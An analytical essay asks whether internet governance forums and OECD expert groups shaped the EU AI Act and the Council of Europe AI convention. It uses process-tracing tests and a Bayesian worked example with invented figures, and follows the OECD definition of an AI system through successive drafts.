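# Did Multistakeholder Internet Governance Forums Influence Binding AI Rules?

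## The forums, the laws and how influence is tested

In multistakeholder internet governance, governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts discuss internet policy together. The best-known venue is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an open meeting that the United Nations has convened every year since 2006. Participants debate policy but do not negotiate texts or take decisions. Europe has a regional counterpart, the European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG), and several international organisations have appointed expert groups with a similar mix of members.

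AI increasingly shapes debate at the IGF and has pushed the "free, open and interoperable Internet" down the programme of political summits, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a quarterly review from the registry for Germany's .de domain. Most of the international texts that have come out of these discussions are soft law, meaning principles, recommendations and voluntary codes that create no legal obligations. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has documented more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, and *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) notes that the vast majority are soft law.

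Binding rules are rarer. Two of the most important, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, date from 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Some countries and US states have passed or drafted their own laws.

Published accounts differ on whether the forums changed what these laws require. DENIC's reviewer states that five principles the OECD adopted in 2019 played a key role in drafting both the AI Act and the convention. An expert group with members from government, business and civil society prepared those principles, so by this account a multistakeholder body influenced both texts. Hoxtell, a researcher at the Global Public Policy Institute, drew on interviews about the convention's negotiation and concluded that the European Commission and the United States dominated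 it, set much of the agenda and shaped the key provisions.

DENIC could be right about the ideas at the start and Hoxtell about the bargaining at the end. But DENIC's statement is a single sentence in a survey of other topics, and it doesn't trace any particular provision from the principles into the law. Hoxtell's finding concerns who held power in the negotiations, not where each phrase came from. Going further requires examining each provision and knowing what each body could do, when each text changed, and what evidence would distinguish influence from coincidence.

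### What each body can do

| Body | Who takes part, and who chooses them | What it produces | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGF (since 2006) | Anyone may attend. The UN appoints a 40-member advisory group that plans the programme. | Session reports, summary messages, papers from working networks | Nothing |
| EuroDIG (since 2008) | Anyone may attend and propose subjects. Volunteers and partner organisations run the programme. | Yearly "Messages" | Nothing |
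| OECD expert group (2018–2019) | An OECD committee of government delegates set it up, with more than 50 experts from governments, business, trade unions, civil society and universities. | The proposal behind the OECD AI Principles | Nothing. The OECD's member governments adopted the Principles, which do not bind. |
| OECD Working Party on AI Governance | Member governments send delegates. Outside experts advise them. | Guidance, and the 2022–2023 revision of the OECD definition of an AI system | Delegates agree on drafts. Higher OECD bodies adopt them, still as soft law. |
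| HLEG, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (2018–2020) | The Commission picked 52 members from academia, industry and civil society after an open call. | Ethics guidelines, policy recommendations, a self-assessment checklist | Only the content of its own advice |
| CAHAI (2019–2021) and CAI (2022–2025), the Council of Europe's AI committees | The 46 member states appoint the voting delegates. Other states, companies, civil society groups and researchers take part without a vote. | CAHAI: a feasibility study and an outline of a treaty. CAI: the draft convention. | Member states settle the draft. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty, and each state chooses whether to ratify. |

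CAI, in the bottom row, differs from the other forums because it was an intergovernmental negotiation, and only its members could decide what went into the treaty. It counts as a multistakeholder forum in the sense that non-governmental observers could speak and submit comments, under rules discussed later. The OECD Working Party is also mostly a body of governments. It shares the acronym AIGO with an older expert group, and writers on AI policy regularly confuse the two. The expert group prepared the 2019 principles, and the Working Party handled the later revision of a single definition.

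The IGF's row changed most recently of the six. For two decades the forum operated under temporary mandates. The UN General Assembly renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, and each renewal brought a debate about whether it should continue. In December 2025 the Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the summit of 2003 and 2005 that had called for the forum, and gave the IGF permanent status within the UN system.

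The IGF gained no new powers when it became permanent. In May 2026 its secretariat published an expert report with 68 recommendations for the forum's future. The experts wanted more "actionable and policy-relevant outputs" and longer-term planning, but kept the principle that the IGF is not a negotiating body. They also advised against a separate track for governments. According to DENIC, the worry is that such a track could over time turn the forum into an intergovernmental organisation with a mandate to negotiate, which several governments have sought without success since 2005. The forum's lack of decision-making power is therefore deliberate, and its supporters have defended it more than once. The next meeting takes place in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026.

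A EuroDIG Message is a suggestion that somebody with authority elsewhere has to take up. At EuroDIG's meeting in Brussels in May 2026, for example, participants used their Messages to propose that the IGF's advisory group and the UN's new scientific panel on AI exchange non-voting liaisons. Members of the advisory group met in Nairobi a month later and postponed the idea. Tracing the influence of any of these bodies starts with finding out whether anybody took up its suggestions.

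How a forum's members are chosen also affects how well its influence can be traced. The Commission chose the HLEG's members and then drafted the AI Act. If the Act resembles the group's guidelines, the experts may have persuaded the Commission, or the Commission may have chosen experts it already agreed with. Nobody selects the IGF's participants, so it is hard to say whose views that forum represents.

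### The two texts and their drafts

The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. It sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, must meet a set of requirements. Some other systems are subject to lighter transparency duties, and most face no new rules. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. The Commission's original proposal did not include this chapter, which was added by the European Parliament and the Council, where member-state governments sit.

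The convention is a treaty, so it binds states, which then have to act through their own law. According to the Council of Europe, it sets out principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, provides remedies for people whose rights an AI system affects, and requires repeated risk assessments. It covers public authorities and private actors working for them. For the rest of the private sector, states can either apply the convention's provisions directly or take "other measures" that fit its purpose. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply its provisions to activities that protect their national security.

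The two sets of drafts developed side by side.

| Date | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| July–Sept 2019 | | Committee of Ministers names AI a priority, then sets up CAHAI |
| Dec 2020 | | CAHAI's feasibility study argues for a binding treaty |
| April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | |
| May 2021 | | CAHAI consults more than 200 participants |
| Dec 2021 | | CAHAI delivers its outline, *Possible Elements of a Legal Framework* |
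| April 2022 | | CAI holds its first meeting |
| Nov 2022 | | EU governments give the Commission a mandate to negotiate |
| Dec 2022 | Council agrees its position | |
| Spring 2023 | | Negotiations begin in earnest |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its amendments | |
| Dec 2023 | Trilogue ends in a political agreement | CAI holds its eighth meeting in the same week |
| March 2024 | Parliament approves the agreed text | CAI finishes its draft, also in the same week |
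| May 2024 | Council adopts the Act | Committee of Ministers adopts the convention |
| July–Sept 2024 | Publication on 12 July, entry into force on 1 August | Opening for signature in Vilnius on 5 September |

A trilogue is the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of an EU law. The closing trilogue on the AI Act and a CAI plenary fell in the same week of December 2023. The timing was probably a coincidence, but the two processes were deliberately linked. Hoxtell learned from interviews that Commission officials purposely slowed the treaty talks in 2022 until they had a mandate from the member states and a clearer view of the AI Act. They wanted a convention that would not conflict with the Act and would include the EU's approach.

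This makes it hard to credit a forum with a passage in the convention. A passage that resembles a forum's output may have come directly from the forum, or from the AI Act through the Commission's negotiators. During the months when both drafts were open, a passage in the AI Act could likewise have come from a forum through the convention.

### Legal status in December 2026

The AI Act is in force, but a good part of it does not apply yet. Its bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and most of the remainder on 2 August 2026. The high-risk requirements were also due to apply on that last date, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the "Digital Omnibus on AI"), postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those inside products such as medical devices or toys,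 according to a Council press release that the EU's diplomatic service published as *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS, 2026).

The delay happened largely because the official technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they meet the requirements, were not ready. The European standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as finished and the rest as still in development. The same amending law added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

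The research service's briefing dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026, but official records give later dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council voted on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The signed regulation is dated 8 July in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply less than a week after that.

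The convention's text is final but does not yet bind anyone. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and, most recently, Albania in June 2026. Signing a treaty of this type signals an intention, but a signatory takes on the obligations by ratifying, and far fewer have done so. The Council of Europe's monthly lists, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), show that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October.

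The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, Eunews reported when the treaty opened for signature. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a Council of Europe member state. Even if three more member states had ratified in November 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 March 2027.

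When it ratified the convention, the EU also declared that it would meet the obligations for private companies through the AI Act. Norway had declared at signature that it would apply the principles directly to private actors, and Ukraine chose other measures. The convention therefore adds little to what the Act already requires of companies in the EU. Hoxtell found that EU officials knew this during the talks and that it guided their whole negotiating position, since they could accept a looser treaty in exchange for wider membership while the Act still applied in the EU.

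Any wording that a forum contributed to the high-risk chapter of the AI Act would be binding law, but providers will not have to act on it until December 2027 at the earliest. Any wording it contributed to the convention would be in a treaty that needs three more ratifications to enter into force.

### What counts as influence

A forum influenced a legal text if the text would have been different without the forum. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, because it compares what happened with something that didn't happen.

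This definition of influence is stricter than the one people usually apply to forums. Attendance isn't enough. The Council of Europe reports that 68 representatives from civil society, academia and industry were "actively involved" in developing the convention, which shows that they took part but not that any article changed because of them. Resemblance isn't enough either, because a law and a forum's report can agree when both repeat what most specialists already thought.

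The strict definition of influence also gives an awkward result when two forums recommend the same things. The HLEG published its ethics guidelines in April 2019 and the OECD adopted its principles in May, and both call for transparency, robustness and accountability. Suppose that either document alone would have been enough to put those ideas into the AI Act. Removing just one of them would then leave the Act unchanged, so by the strict definition neither had any influence, which seems wrong. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and there's no neat way around it. The least bad answer is to specify whether one is imagining the absence of a single forum or of the whole family of them, and to accept that the answers may differ.

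Influence comes in different degrees, and much of the disagreement about forums comes from people having different degrees in mind. The smallest, or at least the hardest to pin down, is influence on the agenda, where a forum gets lawmakers to take up a subject they would have ignored or come to later. CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020 is a possible case, since it argued for a binding treaty over a non-binding text and may have influenced the choice of a treaty. CAHAI can't have put AI itself on the Council of Europe's agenda, because the Committee of Ministers had named AI a priority in July 2019, before CAHAI existed.

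A forum may also supply wording. The leading candidate is the OECD's definition of an AI system, versions of which appear in both the AI Act and the convention. The next section traces it through the drafts. Wording is the easiest kind of influence to detect, because one can compare the texts, but it is also easy to overrate. Lawmakers who have already decided what to regulate may borrow a definition to save work, without changing the duties they would have imposed anyway.

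Companies and civil society groups fight over the obligations themselves, meaning who has to do what and who is exempt. During the convention talks, groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch wanted enforceable rights, independent oversight and explicit bans. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted flexibility on private companies. The final text lets each state choose how to deal with the private sector. That provision is close to what those governments asked for, and it can be explained without any influence from a forum.

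Observers can influence obligations without influencing wording. An observer might, for example, persuade delegates to delete a harmful exemption. The obligations would change, but none of the observer's phrases would appear in the text. Comparing texts will miss such cases, which may be the most important ones.

### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim within a single case. The researcher works out what evidence each step would have left if the claim were true, then looks for it. The method suits this subject because there is only one AI Act, and researchers cannot compare it with one written in a Europe without an IGF.

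Testing a claim of influence starts with breaking it into steps. In *Process-Tracing Methods* (2013), Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen insist on describing a cause as a chain of parts, each with an actor who does something. If a forum supplied a law's wording, people at the forum agreed on the wording, somebody took it to a person involved in the drafting, that person put it into a draft, and it survived the later rounds. Each step should leave its own trace: a published message, an email or a citation, a dated draft, and the final law. The second step usually has the weakest evidence, because it happens in conversations that nobody writes down.

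The evidence for each link is then put through tests of differing strength. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts evidence by how certain we are to find it if the claim is true, and by how unique it is to the claim, meaning how hard it would be to explain if the claim were false. David Collier's article *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) laid out the resulting tests in the form that many political scientists now use.

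A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. A claim must pass to remain possible, but passing proves very little. Timing is the obvious test here. Parliament, Council and Commission settled the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models by December 2023, so a forum discussion from 2024 cannot have influenced it, however similar the language. An IGF session from 2022 would pass, but the IGF holds AI sessions every year, so someone looking for influence could find an earlier session for nearly any provision in the Act.

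A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, such as a drafter's memo crediting the forum or a distinctive phrase copied exactly into the law. For the convention, a good place to look is the Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council of Europe publishes with a treaty, because its drafters sometimes name their sources there. Such evidence strongly supports the claim, but its absence weakens the claim only slightly, since most influence would leave no evidence of this kind.

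Van Evera has two further tests. A straw in the wind is evidence that is neither certain nor unique, such as the fact that a Commission official once spoke on a EuroDIG panel. It can favor a claim or count against it, but cannot settle it. A doubly decisive test is both certain and unique, so it can confirm the claim and eliminate its rivals. These tests are rare and may not exist for closed negotiations.

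Most of the usable evidence comes from comparing drafts. Finding the version of a provision in which wording first appears or disappears narrows the question to a few months and to the people who had access during that time. For the AI Act, one can compare the Commission's proposal, the Council's position, Parliament's amendments and the final text. CAI published several of its drafts in 2023. Drafts show when something changed but almost never why. The record is thinnest for the trilogues, between Parliament's amendments and the final AI Act, where much of the bargaining took place.

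The last piece is the rival explanations, and it's the one that writers on forums tend to skip. Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, in their edited volume *Process Tracing* (2015), advise researchers to cast a wide net for alternatives and to be as tough on them as on the favourite. For AI rules the usual rivals are these:

- A government wanted the provision anyway, and the forum agreed with it.
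- Companies or campaigners got it by lobbying lawmakers directly.
- The forum and the law both copied from an older text.
- The provision came from the other law, for instance from the AI Act into the convention.
- One person sat in both rooms and would have brought the idea along with or without the forum.

Each of these rival explanations can be tested separately. If a government wanted the provision anyway, its position papers from before the forum met should already contain it. If a company lobbied for it, one of its submissions may contain the wording. When a rival explanation fails its hoop test, the case for the forum's influence gets stronger, even without new evidence about the forum.

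Bennett and Checkel also tell researchers to consider the motives of their sources. This matters here because most accounts of forum influence come from people who run or attend forums, while most accounts of government dominance come from officials. For example, the Council of Europe described representatives as "actively involved". An organisation that practises multistakeholder engagement would write that whether or not the 68 representatives had changed the text, so the phrase is very weak evidence of their influence.

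### A worked example with invented numbers

Bennett's contribution to *Process Tracing* makes that last argument exact by expressing the tests in terms of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Its inputs are how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false. Hoop tests and smoking guns are then positions on a sliding scale, and evidence is strong when it is much more likely in one case than in the other.

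An example with an imaginary forum, an imaginary law and invented numbers shows how the reasoning works. Before looking at any evidence, a researcher gives the claim that the forum influenced the law a probability of 50%. The researcher then checks whether the law copies the forum's wording and whether the official record of the drafting mentions the forum.

| What the researcher finds | How likely with influence | How likely without | Belief in influence afterwards |
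|---|---|---|---|
| The law copies the forum's wording | 90% | 5% | about 95% |
| The law does not copy it | 10% | 95% | about 10% |
| The official record mentions the forum | 30% | 2% | about 94% |
| The official record never mentions the forum | 70% | 98% | about 42% |

In the first row, influence and copied wording occur together in 0.45 of all cases (the starting 50% × 90%), and copied wording occurs without influence in 0.025 (the other 50% × 5%). Copied wording therefore occurs in 0.475 of all cases, and the probability of influence given copied wording is 0.45 / 0.475, or about 0.95. In the last row the two shares are 0.35 and 0.49, which gives 0.35 / 0.84, or about 0.42.

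A mention in the official record would raise belief in a forum's influence from 50% to 94%, while silence lowers it only to 42%, because drafters rarely credit anybody, whether or not a forum influenced them. A critic who calls a forum symbolic because no official document cites it is therefore relying on the weakest evidence in the table. In this example, the absence of copied wording is nearly as informative as its presence. That result depends on the assumption that influence would nearly always show up as copied words, which is reasonable for a claim about wording but quite unreasonable for a claim about obligations.

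If the researcher finds both copied wording and official silence, and the two are independent of each other, belief in influence is about 93%, only slightly lower than with the copied wording alone.

The 5% figure is the one most open to dispute. It means that without the forum's influence, the law would almost never contain the same words. Suppose the forum took the phrase from a well-known older document that the drafters also had in front of them. The same words might then appear without influence 45% of the time, and belief in influence after finding them would be 67% instead of 95%, although the texts compared are the same. Researchers therefore need to trace a phrase back from the forum to its source, as well as forward into the law.

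The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. With the original 5%, someone who thinks forums seldom influence anything and starts at 10% will also reach 67% on finding the copied wording, while someone who starts at 50% will reach 95%. Both can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, although by less than before.

Five independent records that don't mention the forum, each with the invented 70% and 98%, would together lower belief from 50% to about 16%. But records of a single negotiation are seldom independent. The same secretariat often writes the agendas, the meeting reports and the commentary, and if it habitually leaves sources out, five documents that don't mention the forum provide little more evidence than one.

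## The definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

If a bank's scoring software does not count as an "AI system", its maker has no obligations under the high-risk chapter of the AI Act, however the software affects loan applicants. The convention sets the same threshold in Article 2. Disagreement over the threshold can stall a policy before anyone discusses duties. New York's city council set up a task force on the city's use of AI in 2017, and its members got stuck on which systems they were supposed to examine. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, concluded from this that small differences in wording can have large effects.

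Computer scientists have no agreed definition of AI for lawmakers to copy. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, repeats a remark by the AI researcher Oliviero Stock that a hundred colleagues would give a hundred definitions, perhaps more. The OECD's member governments approved a definition in May 2019. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use versions of it, as do several national and US state laws. It is less clear who copied whom, because the OECD rewrote its definition in November 2023, while both European texts were still under negotiation.

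### The wording from 2019 to 2024

The table compares the main phrases. Most of the EU wording comes from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a comparison that Spain sent to the member states' ambassadors on 24 November 2023, when it held the Council's rotating Presidency.

| Text | Kind of thing | Objectives | How it works | Outputs, in order | What they affect | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
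|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "machine-based system" | "human-defined" | – | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual environments" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Commission, April 2021 | "software" | "human-defined" | techniques listed in Annex I | "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | environments it interacts with | – |
| Council, Dec 2022 | "system" | "human-defined" | "infers", using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | environments it interacts with | "elements of autonomy" |
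| Parliament, March and June 2023 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | – | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, Nov 2023 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | "infers, from the input it receives" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" |
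| AI Act, Article 3(1) | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | "infers, from the input it receives" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" | "varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

The EU institutions took several phrases from the OECD's definition of an AI system. The Commission copied "for a given set of human-defined objectives" word for word from the 2019 version. Parliament restored "machine-based system", which the Commission had replaced with "software", and adopted the OECD's phrase "varying levels of autonomy". It also deleted "content" from the Commission's list of outputs, which made the list identical to the OECD's 2019 list.

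The OECD's 2023 revision added four other phrases that were already in EU drafts. "Content" had been in the Commission's proposal for two and a half years, "infers" was in the Council's text, and "explicit or implicit" and "physical" were in Parliament's. Judging by the dates alone, EU drafters could have written most of the OECD's new definition.

Two elements of the revision, "adaptiveness after deployment" and the phrase "from the input it receives", had no precedent in any of the three EU positions, and both went into the Act.

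The Act also keeps a phrase that the OECD had just dropped. In a post explaining its revision, the OECD wrote that "operate with varying levels" of autonomy could suggest that a single system's autonomy changes over time, which it had not intended. It therefore changed the sentence to say that autonomy varies between systems. The EU negotiators kept the old phrase from Parliament's draft and added the OECD's new word "adaptiveness", so Article 3(1) combines two OECD definitions written four years apart.

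### Who wrote the OECD's definitions

The OECD's expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris, at MIT and in Dubai. It based its description of an AI system on a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which it credited in its report. Russell and Norvig describe an agent that perceives its environment through sensors, acts on it through actuators, and is evaluated by some measure of performance.

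The 2019 definition describes that agent in policy language. "Human-defined objectives" correspond to the measure of performance, "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to the actions, and "influencing real or virtual environments" to the effect on the world. The group also wrote a fuller description, in which a system takes in inputs from machines or people, abstracts them into a model, and uses "model inference" to arrive at options. The OECD's governments left that part out of the short definition in 2019, but it later appeared in the EU's work on the AI Act.

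The group had members from every camp, so the 2019 text is the product of a multistakeholder forum. The text also draws on a textbook, which raises one of the rival explanations, that the forum and the law both copied an older source. The Commission's own expert group, the HLEG, also started from Russell and Norvig's agent, but the definition it published in December 2018 reads quite differently, with systems that perceive, interpret, reason and choose the best action towards a complex goal. A shared textbook can explain shared ideas, but it can't explain why the Commission's 2021 proposal contains seven consecutive words from the OECD. The Commission took that key phrase from the OECD even though it already had a definition from its own expert group.

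Governments wrote the 2023 revision of the OECD definition. Their delegates in the OECD Working Party on AI Governance discussed it between November 2022 and October 2023, with advice from technical experts. The bodies that represent business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers at the OECD can follow such work and comment on it, but they cannot block it, because the OECD decides by consensus among its members. The digital policy committee above the Working Party agreed the wording on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November, according to the revision history in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*.

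The wider public became involved only after the member countries had approved the new definition, when the OECD posted it on LinkedIn. The OECD published its explanation because so many people commented. The revision was therefore multistakeholder only in a limited sense. People from outside government could give their views, and the experts among them very likely shaped the technical language, but governments decided what to change and when.

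The OECD gave a technical reason for most of the changes. It dropped "human-defined" because a system's objectives may be implicit in its rules or training data. A large language model, for example, acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. "Infers" means computing an output from an input, as when a neural network classifies an object in a photograph. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision.

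The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" partly for diplomatic reasons. It wrote that virtual environments are also real, so contrasting "real" with "virtual" was a mistake, and that the change "aligns with other international processes", which it did not name. Parliament's draft of the AI Act had used "physical or virtual" since at least March.

### The EU's drafts before the revision

The Commission's 2021 proposal combined the OECD's phrase about objectives with a list of techniques in Annex I. To count as AI, software had to be developed with at least one of them. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches together with search and optimisation methods. The proposal would have let the Commission itself amend the list as technology changed.

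According to StandICT.eu, a website on technical standards, "a large number" of member states considered the definition too broad and ambiguous. The incoming Czech Presidency listed it as one of four unresolved issues in the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which it prepared in June for a meeting on 5 July. By late July the Presidency had a new version that kept the basic concepts of the OECD definition but refocused them on machine learning and knowledge-based systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council*. The general approach that the Council adopted in December 2022 dropped the annex, wrote these two families of techniques into the article and left out statistical methods.

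The Council's text also contained the verb "infers". Going by the dates, the Council used the word before the OECD did. But the Council's text describes a system that works from "machine and/or human-provided data and inputs" and then infers how to reach its objectives, and the OECD expert group's fuller description of 2019 has the same sequence and almost the same odd "machine and/or human" formula. A compromise text that the Council's Slovenian Presidency circulated in November 2021 is even closer to the OECD description.

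Most likely, the expert group introduced the idea of inference in 2019, the Council picked it up in 2021, the Working Party put it into the OECD's official definition in 2023, and it reached the AI Act a month later. Comparing the Act with only the OECD's 2019 and 2023 definitions would suggest instead that the OECD took the idea from the EU.

### Parliament's text and the wait for the OECD

Parliament's negotiators settled on a definition in March 2023. Euractiv, a news site covering the EU, saw the text, which appears in Biometric Update's trade-press report *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. The negotiators planned to acknowledge the link with the OECD in the preamble, on grounds of legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance. Euractiv's sources expected them to remove "machine-based", but the phrase remained. Only a plural and a verb form changed between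 March and June.

The choice of the OECD's formula was partly political. Left-of-centre members of the European Parliament had wanted a broader definition, and the OECD-style text suited conservative groups better, according to Biometric Update. In the Council, however, the Spanish Presidency and other governments thought the same text too broad, according to Ceraulo and Reis (2023) in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*. CDT Europe, a civil society group, was itself unhappy with both versions.

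Parliament's definition already had "explicit or implicit" and "physical or virtual", which the OECD adopted only in November 2023, so Parliament did not simply copy the OECD's 2019 definition. Press accounts say that Parliament's negotiators drafted in anticipation of the OECD's revision. That is possible, because the Working Party had been discussing the text since November 2022 and drafts of such documents circulate. Parliament's drafters may also have changed the words themselves, and the OECD followed. The phrase about aligning with "other international processes" fits the second account, at least for "physical". The public dates don't show which account is right, but dated drafts from the Working Party would.

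The evidence about the following months is better. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* reported that in early July 2023 the Spanish Presidency gave governments three options on the definition: move towards Parliament's position, keep the Council's text, or wait for the OECD. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter 33* listed the same options, citing a Euractiv journalist. Both accounts go back to one Presidency paper, so they count as one piece of evidence. Ceraulo and Reis added that a growing number of governments wanted to put off the discussion until September and wait for the OECD, which the paper could not show. A news item reposted as *OECD's Revised AI Definition* makes a stronger claim, that the negotiators suspended talks on the definition until the OECD had finished.

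The Presidency's papers for the trilogues are consistent with negotiators waiting for the OECD's text. The Council of the EU's notes of 25 September and 17 October don't include the definition among the topics for political discussion, and the second was written a day after the OECD committee had agreed its text. This is weak evidence, since negotiators might have left the definition to officials for other reasons. By 24 November, sixteen days after the OECD Council's vote, the new wording was in the column for draft agreements, marked green for confirmation. The definition was not among the twelve disputed topics that ministers and parliamentarians had to discuss when they met on 6 December.

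### Borrowing or joint drafting

In the last step, the EU negotiators plainly borrowed from the OECD. "Adaptiveness after deployment" had appeared in none of the three institutions' positions, and it entered the Act's draft within weeks of the OECD's decision. The order of the outputs is even stronger evidence. The Commission and the Council both listed "content" first. The OECD put it second when it extended its 2019 list, and in the November mark-up the EU negotiators moved "content" from first place to after "predictions". The order of examples in a list has no legal effect, and no company would spend money lobbying for it, so it is hard to think of a reason for the edit other than copying the OECD's sentence.

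Over the whole period from 2019, "borrowing" is a poor description of the relationship between the EU and OECD definitions, because the two bodies overlap. Twenty-two of the EU's 27 member states belong to the OECD, where they make up more than half of the 38 members, and the Commission also takes part in the OECD's work. Governments that had debated the word "infers" in Brussels could debate it again at the OECD. The OECD said it brought forward the revision of its definition, ahead of a general review of its AI Principles, partly to promote alignment with regulation in the EU and Japan. It expected alignment to reinforce the Principles' "foundational position", which gave it good reason to write a definition that its largest bloc of members could adopt.

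At the OECD, governments outside the EU, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, also had to accept the definition, and some of its wording may be theirs. For instance, the British government had proposed in July 2022 to identify AI by its adaptiveness and autonomy, which makes Britain a plausible source for "adaptiveness", a word no EU institution had used.

The Act's definition would probably have been similar if the OECD had not revised its 2019 text. Parliament and the Council would still have needed a compromise by December, and the obvious one was Parliament's text with the Council's "infers" added. That would have been close to the present Article 3(1). It would not have mentioned adaptiveness, but under the Act a system only "may" be adaptive, so systems that are not adaptive are still covered. The Council might also have kept its two families of techniques in the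 article. They are instead in recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles and guide their interpretation.

The 2023 revision clearly influenced the Act's wording but probably had little effect on its coverage. It mainly helped by giving two institutions with opposite complaints a text that neither had written, so both could compromise without conceding to the other.

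The answer changes if we imagine no OECD involvement at all from 2019 onward. Without the expert group's definition, the Commission would have had to start from the HLEG's or write its own, Parliament would have had no neutral text to turn to, and the law would probably not contain "machine-based system" or "varying levels of autonomy". The case for influence is therefore stronger for the multistakeholder group of 2018–2019 than for the intergovernmental Working Party that got most of the attention in 2023.

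### The convention's drafts

The Council of Europe's committee began with its own definition. The draft it published in February 2023 covered algorithmic systems that use statistical or other mathematical methods to carry out functions that are "commonly associated with, or would otherwise require ...", and that assist or replace human decision-makers. The draft included a long list of such functions.

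The chair rewrote this definition for the July version, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and removed the reference to human intelligence. The draft defined an AI system as any algorithmic system that uses "computational methods derived from statistics or other mathematical techniques" and generates content or assists or replaces human decision-making. An asterisk marked the article as a proposal the committee had not yet discussed. The new definition shares almost nothing with the OECD's except the idea of generated content.

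Five months later, the OECD's new definition had replaced the chair's version. Article 2 of the Council of Europe's draft published on 18 December 2023 uses it almost word for word, with "may influence" in place of "can influence". The article has no square brackets, which negotiators put around disputed words, while the next article, on scope, has three competing options. The final treaty keeps the wording with minor edits.

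Paragraph 23 of the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that the convention's definition of an AI system is "drawn from the latest revised definition" of the OECD. It gives two reasons: the quality of the work by the OECD and its experts, and the need to harmonise terminology so that countries can apply different instruments coherently. This confirmation from the drafters is unusually clear evidence, a smoking gun in Van Evera's sense, and the dates and wording are consistent with it.

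Whoever prepared Article 2 of the convention took the wording, at least, from the OECD's text and not from the AI Act. The convention contains the OECD's second sentence, which says that different systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness. The AI Act lacks that sentence and has the older phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which appears nowhere in the convention. The AI Act was a plausible route because the EU negotiators had the OECD wording in their own draft by 24 November, and the Commission negotiated for the EU in Strasbourg.

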